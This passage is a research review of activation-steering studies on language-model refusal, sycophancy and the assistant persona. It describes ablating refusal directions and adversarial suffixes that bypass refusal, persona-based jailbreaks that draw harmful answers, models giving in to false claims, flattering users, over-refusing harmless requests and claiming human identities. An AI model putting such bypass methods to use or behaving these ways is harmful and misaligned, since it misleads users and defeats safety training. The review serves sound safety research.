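Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still suppressed refusal much better than random vectors did, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. So at least in that model, the original direction doesn't account for all of refusal.

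Text can also suppress one of these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes that would do this, and the ones they found bypassed refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. This is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' result that almost no prompt reproduces an edited state exactly, because a suffix can lower one component of the activations without matching all the others.

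*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) offers independent evidence for more than one route to breaking refusal. It studies a direction for abstention, which means withholding an answer for lack of knowledge. Steering against this direction also broke refusal of harmful requests. The experimenters then removed the part of the abstention vector that overlapped with the refusal direction and steered with the rest. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of valid replies that didn't refuse fell only from 88% to 87%. On Gemma 2, it fell by 46 percentage points, so much of the effect there had come from the overlap.

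How many directions does an experimenter need, then? Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, edited Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with one, two, three and five directions at a time. They counted an ablation as successful only if the reply no longer refused and was still coherent:

score = average of (1 − refusal) × coherence

where both terms are 0 or 1 for each reply. For refusals that came from safety training, one direction already gave nearly the full effect, even when the prompt also told the model to decline harmful requests. Yet different ways of computing the direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well. This removes most of the apparent conflict with Wollschläger and colleagues. A single direction can be enough to switch refusal off even if many other directions would also have done it.

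Directions that have the same effect on behaviour can have different effects inside the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a direction taken from a probe with one taken from an automatic decomposition of the activations into features. The two directions changed the model's internal states in different ways, but their effects on its behaviour were indistinguishable.

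### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse because a request is too vague, because it asks for something they can't do, or because they don't know the answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Most categories used the same harmless prompts for the subtraction, which would tend to make their directions look more alike, so the real differences may be larger.

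However, adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Whichever one Joad and colleagues used, steering more strongly made the model refuse more requests, both harmless ones and those that called for refusal. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. Some led it to cite a policy, others to ask for missing information or to deflect.

Ablation separated the categories better than addition did. Removing the safety direction largely stopped refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague, incomplete, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. To suppress refusal in all 11 categories, Joad and colleagues had to compute a direction from a mixture of them. A vector that can trigger any kind of refusal when added may therefore stop only some kinds when ablated.

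Categories from different datasets differ in topic and wording as well as in the reason for refusing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this with 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and form. In each set, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist, so the model should refuse for lack of knowledge. Another asks about something real but sensitive, so the model should refuse on safety grounds. The other two are controls, minimal rewordings of the first two that the model should answer.

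Subtracting the controls gave a knowledge direction and a safety direction. At the layer where they agreed best, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models, which is higher than Joad and colleagues' typical figures. Better matching may explain some of that, although the two studies also compared different categories. Son and colleagues report in addition that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the axis halfway between them. This sounds like stronger evidence of a shared mechanism, but it follows from the similarity itself. For two unit vectors with cosine similarity c, the component is always

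√((1 + c) / 2)

which is 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79.

Son and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate safety refusals from their controls, and it was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. The safety contrast therefore seems to capture more of what the two kinds of refusal share. They conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason in its upper layers.

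Wang and colleagues found a sharper divide between trained-in refusal and refusal on instruction. They prompted the two models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Ablating the safety direction did little to stop these refusals. Ablating directions computed specifically for prompted refusal worked no better, even with five removed at once. Llama 3.1 8B kept refusing, and on Qwen2.5 3B the edit damaged the replies. The directions for prompted refusal were computed from the ends of finished replies, some refusing and some agreeing, so they may reflect how a refusal reads more than what causes it. Still, the same edit that removed trained-in refusal left prompted refusal mostly intact, which fits Castillo and colleagues' finding that subtracting a direction removed little of a prompted behaviour.

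The refusal direction can also vary by language. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the direction for Belarusian closely matches the English one, while those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverge substantially. For Bashkir, the similarity was about zero at the layer used for English, partly because the refusal signal peaked in later layers. *Minionese* (2026), which tested three other models, found that one direction accounts for nearly all the refusal that languages share. It attributes failures in the languages where the models did worst to an earlier step, the recognition of harm, rather than to a refusal direction that points the wrong way. If that is right, editing refusal in such a language would achieve little, because the model barely detects the harm in a request.

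### Choosing what to contrast

These results depend heavily on the contrast set. Arditi and colleagues kept only harmful instructions that the model was inclined to refuse and harmless ones that it was inclined to answer. Harm and refusal therefore always occurred together, so averaging over more examples could not separate them. Separating them would require harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

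Matched prompts like Son and colleagues' remove differences in topic and wording, but they are hard to produce. The researchers started with 384 pairs of refusal prompts that had passed their quality checks and ended with 213 sets, partly because they required all six models to refuse and answer as intended. This requirement makes the contrast clean but restricts it to clear-cut cases, so a direction found this way may work less well on borderline requests.

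Researchers also need to check that a direction affects refusal and little else. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, removing the direction made the model less likely to refuse open-ended questions about hazardous subjects but left its probability of picking the correct letter on multiple-choice questions essentially unchanged, so the edit had not simply changed how much the model knew. Arditi and colleagues found little change on most general tests, but accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This drop was about 40% smaller on average with Wollschläger and colleagues' directions, so some of it came from the method of finding the direction rather than from removing refusal itself.

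### Scoring refusal and harm separately

The cheapest way to count refusals is to search the reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues did this, but they also had a separate model, Llama Guard 2, judge whether each reply was harmful. The two scores can disagree in either direction:

- **No refusal and no harm.** An edited Llama 3 70B, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, cheerfully explained that it is round. An edited Gemma 7B responded to a request for bomb-making instructions with something closer to a bath bomb.
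- **Refusal and harm together.** An edited Qwen 72B opened by saying that it couldn't help with illegal activities, then outlined how to carry one out.

Phrase matching would count the first two replies as successes for the edit and the third as a failure. The flat-Earth reply does show a change in whether the model declines, but only the third reply matters for judging whether the edit makes the model dangerous.

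A language model used as judge can draw finer distinctions, but its results depend on which definition it applies. The judge in *Who's asking?* accepted any reply that began to answer or indicated willingness to do so, which is a looser standard than requiring harmful content. Human raters also often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.415, and adding the judge lowered it to 0.378. The judge was therefore nearly as consistent as the people, but with this much disagreement, a difference of a few percentage points between two edits means little.

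Phrase matching would also count an edit that produces gibberish as a success. Wang and colleagues' coherence requirement and the validity check in *Abstention is not Refusal* guard against this.

### Refusing too much

An edit that strengthens refusal usually also causes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Joad and colleagues measured both on 200 prompts, divided equally into requests that the unedited model rightly refused, wrongly answered, wrongly refused and rightly answered. Separating these groups also helps in experiments that remove refusal, because a fall in the overall refusal rate could mean that the model now answers harmful requests, or harmless ones it used to refuse. When Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, the model answered more of both kinds, and over-refusal dropped towards zero.

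Their 11 directions gave nearly the same trade-off, but all were differences in means, so directions computed another way might cause less over-refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues compared difference-in-means directions with their gradient-based ones on XSTest, a benchmark containing both harmless requests that sound harmful and truly harmful ones. At any given rate of over-refusal, the gradient-based directions made the models refuse more of the harmful requests. The trade-off therefore seems to depend more on how researchers compute the direction than on which kind of refusal they compute it from.

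## Repeating the test on sycophancy

Testing whether sycophancy persists involves telling the model to stop. Developers also want the model not to flatter users, so its training gives no particular reason to expect resistance to that instruction. A prompt that tries to get past a model's refusals differs because it asks for something the developers trained the model to withhold. Pushback such as "Are you sure?" brings sycophancy out, so a study in which models give in to it has measured how sycophantic they are, but not whether a prompt can make them stop.

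Post-training is also less clearly the source of the behaviour. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with invented experts who backed a wrong answer. With two experts, the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B chose the experts' answer 96% of the time and the base version 61%. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) applied group pressure instead, mostly by showing a model other models' arguments for a wrong answer. Unlike Nguyen and colleagues, they used only questions that the model answered confidently without pressure. Across four model families, the base versions gave in at least as often as the post-trained ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Post-training seems to strengthen some kinds of deference, but deference may well begin before it.

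### Flips, opinions and praise

The most common measure is the flip rate, which counts how often a challenge makes the model give up a correct answer:

flip rate = answers that change from correct to wrong / answers that were correct at first

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, challenged Gemma 3 4B's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model stayed correct on 31% of questions and went from correct to wrong on 21%, so its flip rate was 21 / (31 + 21), or about 40%. The formula leaves out the 11% of questions on which the model went from wrong to correct, because those changes were improvements.

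A model can also withdraw an answer without giving another. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, counted these cases separately. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B flipped about equally often, in 41.8% and 43.1% of conversations, but Llama abandoned its answer in 8.2% and Qwen in 1.4%. Plain doubt was the most effective challenge on Qwen, while an appeal to the user's feelings was the most effective on Llama and tied for the least effective on Qwen. A test with only one kind of pushback could therefore rank either model as more sycophantic.

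Grading can also go wrong if it only searches each reply for the correct answer. "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" would be marked correct because it contains "Mars", even though the model has abandoned that answer. Aamir and Bin Adil found that this method understated sycophancy by about 18 percentage points on Qwen and 24 on Llama. Their own grading, which used a language model as the judge, also failed at first because the program that read the verdicts found "CORRECT" inside "INCORRECT". They noticed the error when a model with 1.5 billion parameters appeared to get every question right.

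Opinion matching measures something else, namely whether the model sides with a view that the user has stated. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used 300 philosophical questions with two possible answers, one of which matched the user's view. They asked each question with the answers in both orders, because Gemma 2 27B chose option A 93% of the time. Their score is

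log p(answer that matches the user's view) − log p(other answer)

and a positive value means that the model leans towards the user. But the model might have favoured that answer anyway. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, dealt with this by having the user take each side in turn. Llama 3 8B agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it disagreed about as often with the reverse, so it had a stable preference. On cats and dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took.

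Neither measure detects flattery. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of the user's contribution without changing the model's position. Measuring flattery requires a separate classifier or judge.

### Instructions and edits on the same models

Genadi and colleagues compared a system prompt with several activation edits on two small models. The prompt told the model to be truthful and not to agree blindly with a user who was wrong. For the edits, they trained probes to recognise sycophantic replies and pushed the activations away from the direction each probe had learned. They did this in the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention heads whose probes were most accurate. The table gives flip rates on TruthfulQA in percent.

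| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |

Steering the attention heads worked better than the system prompt on both models. On Llama, though, a random direction in the heads removed 9 of the 27 points, so part of the effect there may come simply from disturbing the model.

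The flip rate also somewhat overstates the edit's advantage, because the system prompt made the models' first answers more accurate and so gave them more correct answers to lose. After the challenge, Llama's accuracy was nearly the same with the prompt (48.2%) as with the edit (49.3%). Gemma still did clearly better with the edit, at 53.6% against 48.1%.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, the prompt and the edit lowered Llama's flip rate by similar amounts, from 63.9% to 58.3% with the prompt and 58.8% with the edit. Only the edit helped Gemma. The prompt was again a single fixed instruction, while Genadi and colleagues tuned the number of heads and the strength of the edit.

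The other edits' failure is surprising, because probes at the same locations were very accurate. On Gemma, a probe on the residual stream recognised sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy and one on the MLP outputs with 97.3%. The best attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, attended mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering these heads interrupts the flow of information from the user's doubt to the new answer. Some of the probes' accuracy may come from recognising an apology the model had already written, because the labelled examples include the model's second reply.

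In Buchan's experiment, changing the prompt worked better than editing the activations. The original prompt told Llama 3 8B to act as a friend in a casual conversation, and on the seven topics where it was sycophantic, it agreed with the user 93% of the time. A neutral prompt, which asked the same questions without the friend role, cut this to 5%, and casting the model as an expert cut it to 2%. Steering with a difference in means cut it to 9% but also made the model about a fifth less likely to agree with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. With the neutral prompt, the model still endorsed every true statement. However, the friend role had produced most of the sycophancy, so removing it is a weaker test of persistence than keeping it and telling the model not to be sycophantic.

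Kumarappan and Mujoo left the pressure in place and tried five defensive system prompts. With the best one, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave in fell by 65 percentage points under the kind of pressure the prompt was written for, but by only 14 to 28 points under other kinds. Adding one participant who argued for the correct answer, which also only adds text to the prompt, cut the rate by 54 to 73 points under every framing they tried. Against this sort of pressure, giving the model a reason to believe the correct answer seems to work more reliably than instructing it to resist.

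### Steering towards a sceptic

An edit can reduce sycophancy even if it wasn't computed from examples of sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues took vectors for three doubting characters, Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, from the persona library of Lu and colleagues. They compared these with a targeted vector computed from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. On average, the three character vectors achieved 68% of the targeted vector's reduction in the opinion-matching score on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen 3 32B.

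The Gemma result is more convincing than the Qwen result, although its percentage is lower. Random vectors of the same strength barely changed Gemma's score. On Qwen, they lowered the score by an average of roughly a third to a half as much as the characters did, and their effects varied widely. The targeted vector's effect on Qwen was no easier to distinguish from the random ones than the characters' effect was. Qwen's 98% therefore compares two effects that may both be partly nonspecific.

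Kelkar and colleagues tested whether sceptical characters simply made Qwen disagree with everything. They gave it eight true and eight false claims, and under the Skeptic and Judge vectors it gave the correct fact all 16 times. This is reassuring, but the test was small. The characters' effects were hard to predict from their names. Agreeable characters such as Peacekeeper didn't reliably increase sycophancy. Vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced it on both models, but this required steering towards these characters on Gemma and away from them on Qwen.

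The doubting characters' vectors were also nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. As with refusal, quite different directions can have similar effects on behaviour.

### Large and small improvements that need care

Nguyen and colleagues got their largest reduction on the post-trained Llama 3 8B, where steering lowered agreement with the wrong experts from 96.1% to 25.1%. Four of their five models ended between 24% and 26% in their best conditions. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that steering moves the models into a similar state in which they no longer defer. But these are questions with four options. A model that ignores the experts and answers correctly with probability a will still land on their wrong answer by accident with probability

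(1 − a) / 3

if its errors are evenly spread. A model that is right 60% of the time would match the experts on about 13% of questions. A rate of 25% corresponds to a = 0.25, which is guessing. The steered models may therefore have stopped deferring because they had stopped answering the question, and the way to find out is to measure their accuracy after steering. The published formula adds to the doubt. It defines the vector as the contribution of the words that drove the sycophantic answer and then adds it with a positive sign, which should increase deference if it does anything specific.

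*Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) reports a more modest improvement. Its benchmark makes a model choose between a well-reasoned reply and a sycophantic one. Steering Qwen2.5 7B raised its accuracy on 45 held-out items from 66.67% to 75.76%. The error breakdown implies that errors fell from 15 to 11, which would make the second figure 75.56%. Even if steering corrected four items and spoiled none, the change would not be statistically significant.

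The types of remaining errors also changed. The model chose emotionally validating replies twice, down from seven times, but chose hedged agreement, which uses cautious wording to avoid open disagreement, seven times, up from four. With so few items this is only a hint, but an edit could plausibly fail this way, and a measure of open agreement would miss it.

*Beacon* also tested prompts on twelve other models, giving each an instruction aimed at the errors it made most often. Accuracy fell in six of them, and Gemma 2 27B dropped from 93% to 61%. Since Qwen2.5 7B was not among the twelve, these results don't show whether a prompt would have done worse than the edit on that model.

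### A failed search for a direction

Steering the residual stream against sycophancy usually assumes that it contains a direction corresponding to giving in. Aamir and Bin Adil tested for one before steering anything. They used questions on which a model had flipped under some kinds of pushback and held firm under others. For each question, they subtracted the average activation before a hold from the average before a flip, then averaged these differences over all the questions. They compared activations within each question because models give in more easily on some questions than on others, so a direction found without this matching might only reflect the topic.

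They scored the direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip lies further along it than a randomly chosen hold. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the score was 0.81 on the same 52 conversations that had produced the direction. But with 1,536 dimensions per activation and only 52 examples, a difference in means can separate the examples it was computed from under almost any labelling.

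Their protocol guards against this in four ways:

- **Held-out questions.** They scored the conversations about each question with a direction computed only from the other questions.
- **Shuffled labels.** They repeated the whole procedure 20 times with the labels mixed up, to see what scores meaningless data would give.
- **A known signal.** They ran the same procedure on prompts with and without pushback, which certainly differ.
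- **A pass mark.** They decided in advance that a usable direction must score at least 0.70.

Qwen reached 0.582, barely above its limit of 0.574 for shuffled labels. Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.548, below its limit of 0.581. The known signal scored 1.000 on both models. Because neither model passed, Aamir and Bin Adil did not go on to steer, as they had planned.

This result is good evidence against a strong linear signal at that point in those two models, and it is consistent with Genadi and colleagues' failure to steer from the residual stream. It also casts doubt on any direction that researchers have tested only on the data that produced it. It doesn't rule out a signal in the attention heads, in larger models or spread over several directions. The control was also much easier than the real test, since an extra message in the prompt is easy to detect.

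The contrast was also stricter than the usual one for refusal. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, but a refusal test as strict as this one would compare refused and answered versions of the same harmful request. A direction might push a model towards giving in without predicting which answers the model will give up when its activations are not edited. Buchan could predict agreement on new topics from Llama 3 8B's activations with an AUROC of 0.81, but the topic itself helps with that prediction, because the model readily agrees about cats and almost never agrees that the Earth is flat.

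### Does the model register the error?

A model that agrees with a false claim may have failed to detect the error, or it may encode the error and agree anyway. In the second case, something in the model overrides what it has learned, and an edit might only have to remove that override.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its intermediate layers to show the answer each would favour if the computation stopped there. On Llama 3.1 8B, a preference for the correct answer developed around layers 16 to 19 when the prompt contained no opinion. When the user stated a wrong opinion, the preference moved to the user's answer over the same layers. Wang and colleagues call this an override, but it looks more like prevention, because they also observe that the model never formed a strong preference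 for the correct answer when the opinion was present.

They also used activation patching, replacing the activations at one layer with those from the run without an opinion. This reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, but it shows little about where the override happens, because they patched layer 32, the model's last layer, where the answer is nearly complete.

Kumarappan and Mujoo traced the change caused by group pressure in the same model to layers 14 to 18. Patching in unpressured activations from layer 18 onwards restored 96% of the lost probability of the correct answer. They also trained a probe to read the correct answer from unpressured activations. Under pressure, the probe was right only 19% of the time at the last layer, below the 25% expected from guessing. By that layer, the wrong answer had largely replaced the correct one.

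*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models register the error. Pandey ranked attention heads in twelve models by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users with correct and incorrect beliefs. In a typical model, about two thirds of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed the model's accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore help the model avoid sycophancy but aren't needed for judging facts.

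However, Pandey compared incorrect beliefs with correct ones, not replies in which the model gave in with replies in which it held firm. The results show that models generally register a user's error under pressure, but they provide less evidence on whether the signal is equally strong in the replies that agree with the user. Pandey's findings are compatible with the other two studies, because a model could register that a claim is wrong without representing the correct answer.

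### Several behaviours under one name

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user all come from one general tendency to please. They computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each behaviour. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

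Steering could also change one behaviour without much affecting the others. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3 30B, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points, while the most affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0. The separation was less clean on Llama 3.1 8B, where steering towards praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and one of the others by 7.9. Because the unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims in this test, these figures mostly show that steering can selectively add sycophancy, rather than remove it.

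This may explain why Buchan's edit also weakened agreement with true statements. Buchan computed the direction from agreement and disagreement in general and applied it at layer 8 of 32, which may be too early for the two kinds of agreement to have separated. Buchan did find differences between them at that layer, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. Edits in later layers might be more selective, although Buchan's had almost no effect at layer 24.

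### How much of the asymmetry carries over

The advantage of edits over prompts is weaker for sycophancy than for refusal. In the most direct comparison, steering attention heads clearly beat a system prompt on Gemma, but on Llama its lead depended on the measure and the questions. In Buchan's experiment, changing the prompt worked better than the edit. Nobody in these studies searched for the best instruction as thoroughly as attackers search for ways around refusal, so prompts could probably do better.

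The closest parallel to refusal is the model's resistance to a user's false belief. In Pandey's tests, removing one direction raised sycophantic agreement in Gemma 2 27B from 10.5% to 100%. Later post-training made Llama 3.3 70B a tenth as sycophantic as Llama 3.1 70B, but the same kind of edit still raised its sycophancy by 27 percentage points. In these cases, as with refusal, the edit makes the model go along with the user. Making a sycophantic model accurate is harder because it has to stop deferring and also produce the correct answer.

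## Testing and stabilising the assistant persona

Researchers test whether the assistant persona persists by trying to make the model speak as someone else. Prompts are effective at this. An attacker can usually get harmful answers from a chat model by giving it a suitable role, and some ordinary conversations unintentionally draw it out of character. Researchers have therefore used edits to the model's activations to stabilise the persona as well as to remove it.

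### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues published a method for finding the direction of a character trait, which they call a persona vector, from only a short description of the trait. As Lambert describes it, the experimenter gives a strong language model the trait's name and definition and has it write pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The model under study then answers questions under both prompts. The experimenter averages the activations over all the tokens of each reply and takes the difference between the means of the two sets of replies. This gives one vector per layer, and the one that steers the model most strongly becomes the persona vector.

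Replies don't always show the trait that the prompt asked for. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) therefore had a judge model score each reply for the trait and for coherence, and kept only those that passed on both. Without this filter, the average for evil would include refusals to play an evil character.

Adding a multiple of the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. In Lambert's illustration with an "evil" vector, the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical at a strength of 0.5. At 1.5 the model suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Vectors can also be combined, though the traits don't always shift equally. Feng and colleagues, whose work Lambert describes, made vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five personality dimensions.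 Adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors together raised extraversion by 1.13 points but openness, the dimension that "inventive" belongs to, by only 0.20.

A persona vector is computed from the difference a system prompt makes to a model's activations, so steering with it imitates part of what an instruction does. Prompts also move the activations along this vector, and the component along it at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model fine-tuned to be evil, successful attacks that appealed to the evil persona raised the component along the evil vector, while direct harmful requests that failed left it near its baseline. The attacks and the direct requests differ in both wording and success, so the comparison doesn't show which of these the component tracks.

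### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues applied a similar method to whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and hive. They asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Different characters could answer the questions differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. For the default assistant, they asked the same questions with no system prompt or with a bland one such as "Respond as yourself".

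A judge model sorted the replies into full role-play, partial role-play (where the tested model still identified itself as an AI) and no role-play. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately and dropped any set with fewer than ten replies. That left 377 to 463 role vectors, depending on the model.

They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors. The first component was much the same in all three models, with characters such as bard and ghost at one end and professional roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The default assistant lay almost at the professional end of this component, but well inside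 the range of roles on each of the next nine.

This led them to define the Assistant Axis as

axis = mean(h as the default assistant) − mean(vectors for full role-play)

At the middle layer of each model, the difference in means had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. The paper recommends using the difference in means because the first component may not represent the same thing in every model. In the older Llama 3.1 70B, the first component didn't clearly separate the assistant from other characters.

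A full replication may not need all 275 roles. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recomputed the English axis for Qwen 3 32B from 30 roles and 50 questions. The recomputed axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the similarity between two runs of their smaller version.

Because the second mean includes every other character, the axis measures how far a model is from its default but reveals little about which character it has adopted. An angel and a demon, for example, are about equally far from the default. Some of that distance may come from playing any character at all. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which breaks activations into small features, found two that shift a model between writing as a detached assistant and as an immersed character. One of them was active in only 7.7% of the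 assistant samples but in essentially all the role-play samples.

### Steering away from the assistant

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" The unedited models usually accepted the role but still said they were AI systems. When steered away from the assistant, they were more likely to drop that identity. Asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen normally named Alibaba as its developer, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama took on new identities most often, split evenly between human and nonhuman, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman ones. Under very strong steering, the models wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

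The system prompt supplied the role of economist or lawyer, and steering weakened the model's habit of remaining an AI assistant while playing that role. Because the edit and the prompt worked together, the experiment doesn't show that the edit succeeds where prompts fail.

### What a role in the prompt can do

Lu and colleagues also tested 1,100 persona-based attacks from a collection that Shah and colleagues published in 2023. Each pairs a harmful question with a system prompt that casts the model as someone likely to answer it. The three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these attacks, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions without the role. The judge agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of 200 replies, so errors in judging can't explain a gap this large.

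This is strong evidence that trained-in behaviour does not generally resist prompts. Nobody adapted the attacks to these models, and the collection was more than a year old when the newest of the three came out. The attacks did have the advantage of being in the system prompt, where developers put instructions they want a model to follow. But a role can also work from elsewhere in the prompt. Yoo and colleagues placed a well-known role-play attack directly before harmful requests in nine languages, and Qwen 3 32B gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of them.

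Edits that pushed in the same direction as the attack added little to its effect. With the strongest steering away from the assistant, the rate in Yoo and colleagues' test rose from 51.1% to 57.7%, and Lu and colleagues also found only a slight increase. These results don't compare edits and prompts fairly, because the attack had already caused most of the increase before the edit was applied. A fair comparison would also steer the model on the harmful questions without the attack, where the rate starts at a few percent.

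Steering towards the assistant had a much larger effect, cutting the harmful rate in Yoo and colleagues' test to 22.9%. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the steered models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was cast as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, the steered model recommended boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism. Counting only refusals would have missed most of this improvement.

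### Drift without an attack

A model can also leave the assistant persona when nobody is attacking it, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations per target model for each combination of subject and simulated user, and measured where the target model's replies fell on the axis.

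Coding conversations kept the models near the assistant end, and writing mostly did too, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a particular creative voice. Emotional and philosophical conversations moved all three models much further away. Messages that caused this drift included confessions of vulnerability and demands that the model describe its own experience. Technical questions, editing and requests for a checklist moved the models toward the assistant end.

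Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message rather than on the model's previous position. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. These results suggest a more immediate effect than the slow accumulation that Lambert describes and the word "drift" implies. A conversation can still decline gradually if the user's messages become steadily more intense, as they did in several of the case studies.

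A model can be far from the assistant end without being harmful. Lu and colleagues put models into different roles in a first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation (the correlation squared). Much of the rest presumably depends on which character the model has adopted. Still, replies close to the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so the axis is more useful for recognising a safe state than for predicting a dangerous one.

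The reassuring result for coding may not extend to long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations and found drift in long coding sessions where the model works as an agent, mainly in how the models identified themselves and in their tone. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Summarising the earlier context to save space didn't reliably restore the persona. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because *ContextEcho* used sessions far longer than 15 turns and measured behaviour rather than position on the axis.

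### Capping the drift

Capping, unlike steering, alters only activations that fall below a threshold along the axis. To choose that threshold, Lu and colleagues measured activations along the axis in about 912,000 replies from the default assistant and from models showing various roles and traits. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 in Qwen and 56 to 71 in Llama, which are fairly late in both models. They don't report capping results for Gemma.

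The 25th percentile is reportedly roughly where the average assistant reply falls. This is a little surprising, because the assistant lies near the top of the axis and one might expect most role-play to fall below it. Anyone repeating the method would do well to measure the default assistant's component and compare it with the threshold, rather than rely on the percentile alone.

With these settings, capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. The benchmarks tested instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), mathematics (GSM8k) and emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). The researchers included EQ-Bench because they suspected that holding a model near its default might weaken its softer skills.

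The 60% is a relative reduction, so if 65.3% of attacks got harmful answers, it would lower that share to about 26%, and it would lower 88.5% to about 35%. Both are still far above the rate without an attack. Lu and colleagues also used results from these tests to choose the settings, which they then checked on individual conversations, so the figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat. The attacks were again fixed, so an adaptive attacker might find a role that gets harmful answers without moving the model far along the axis.

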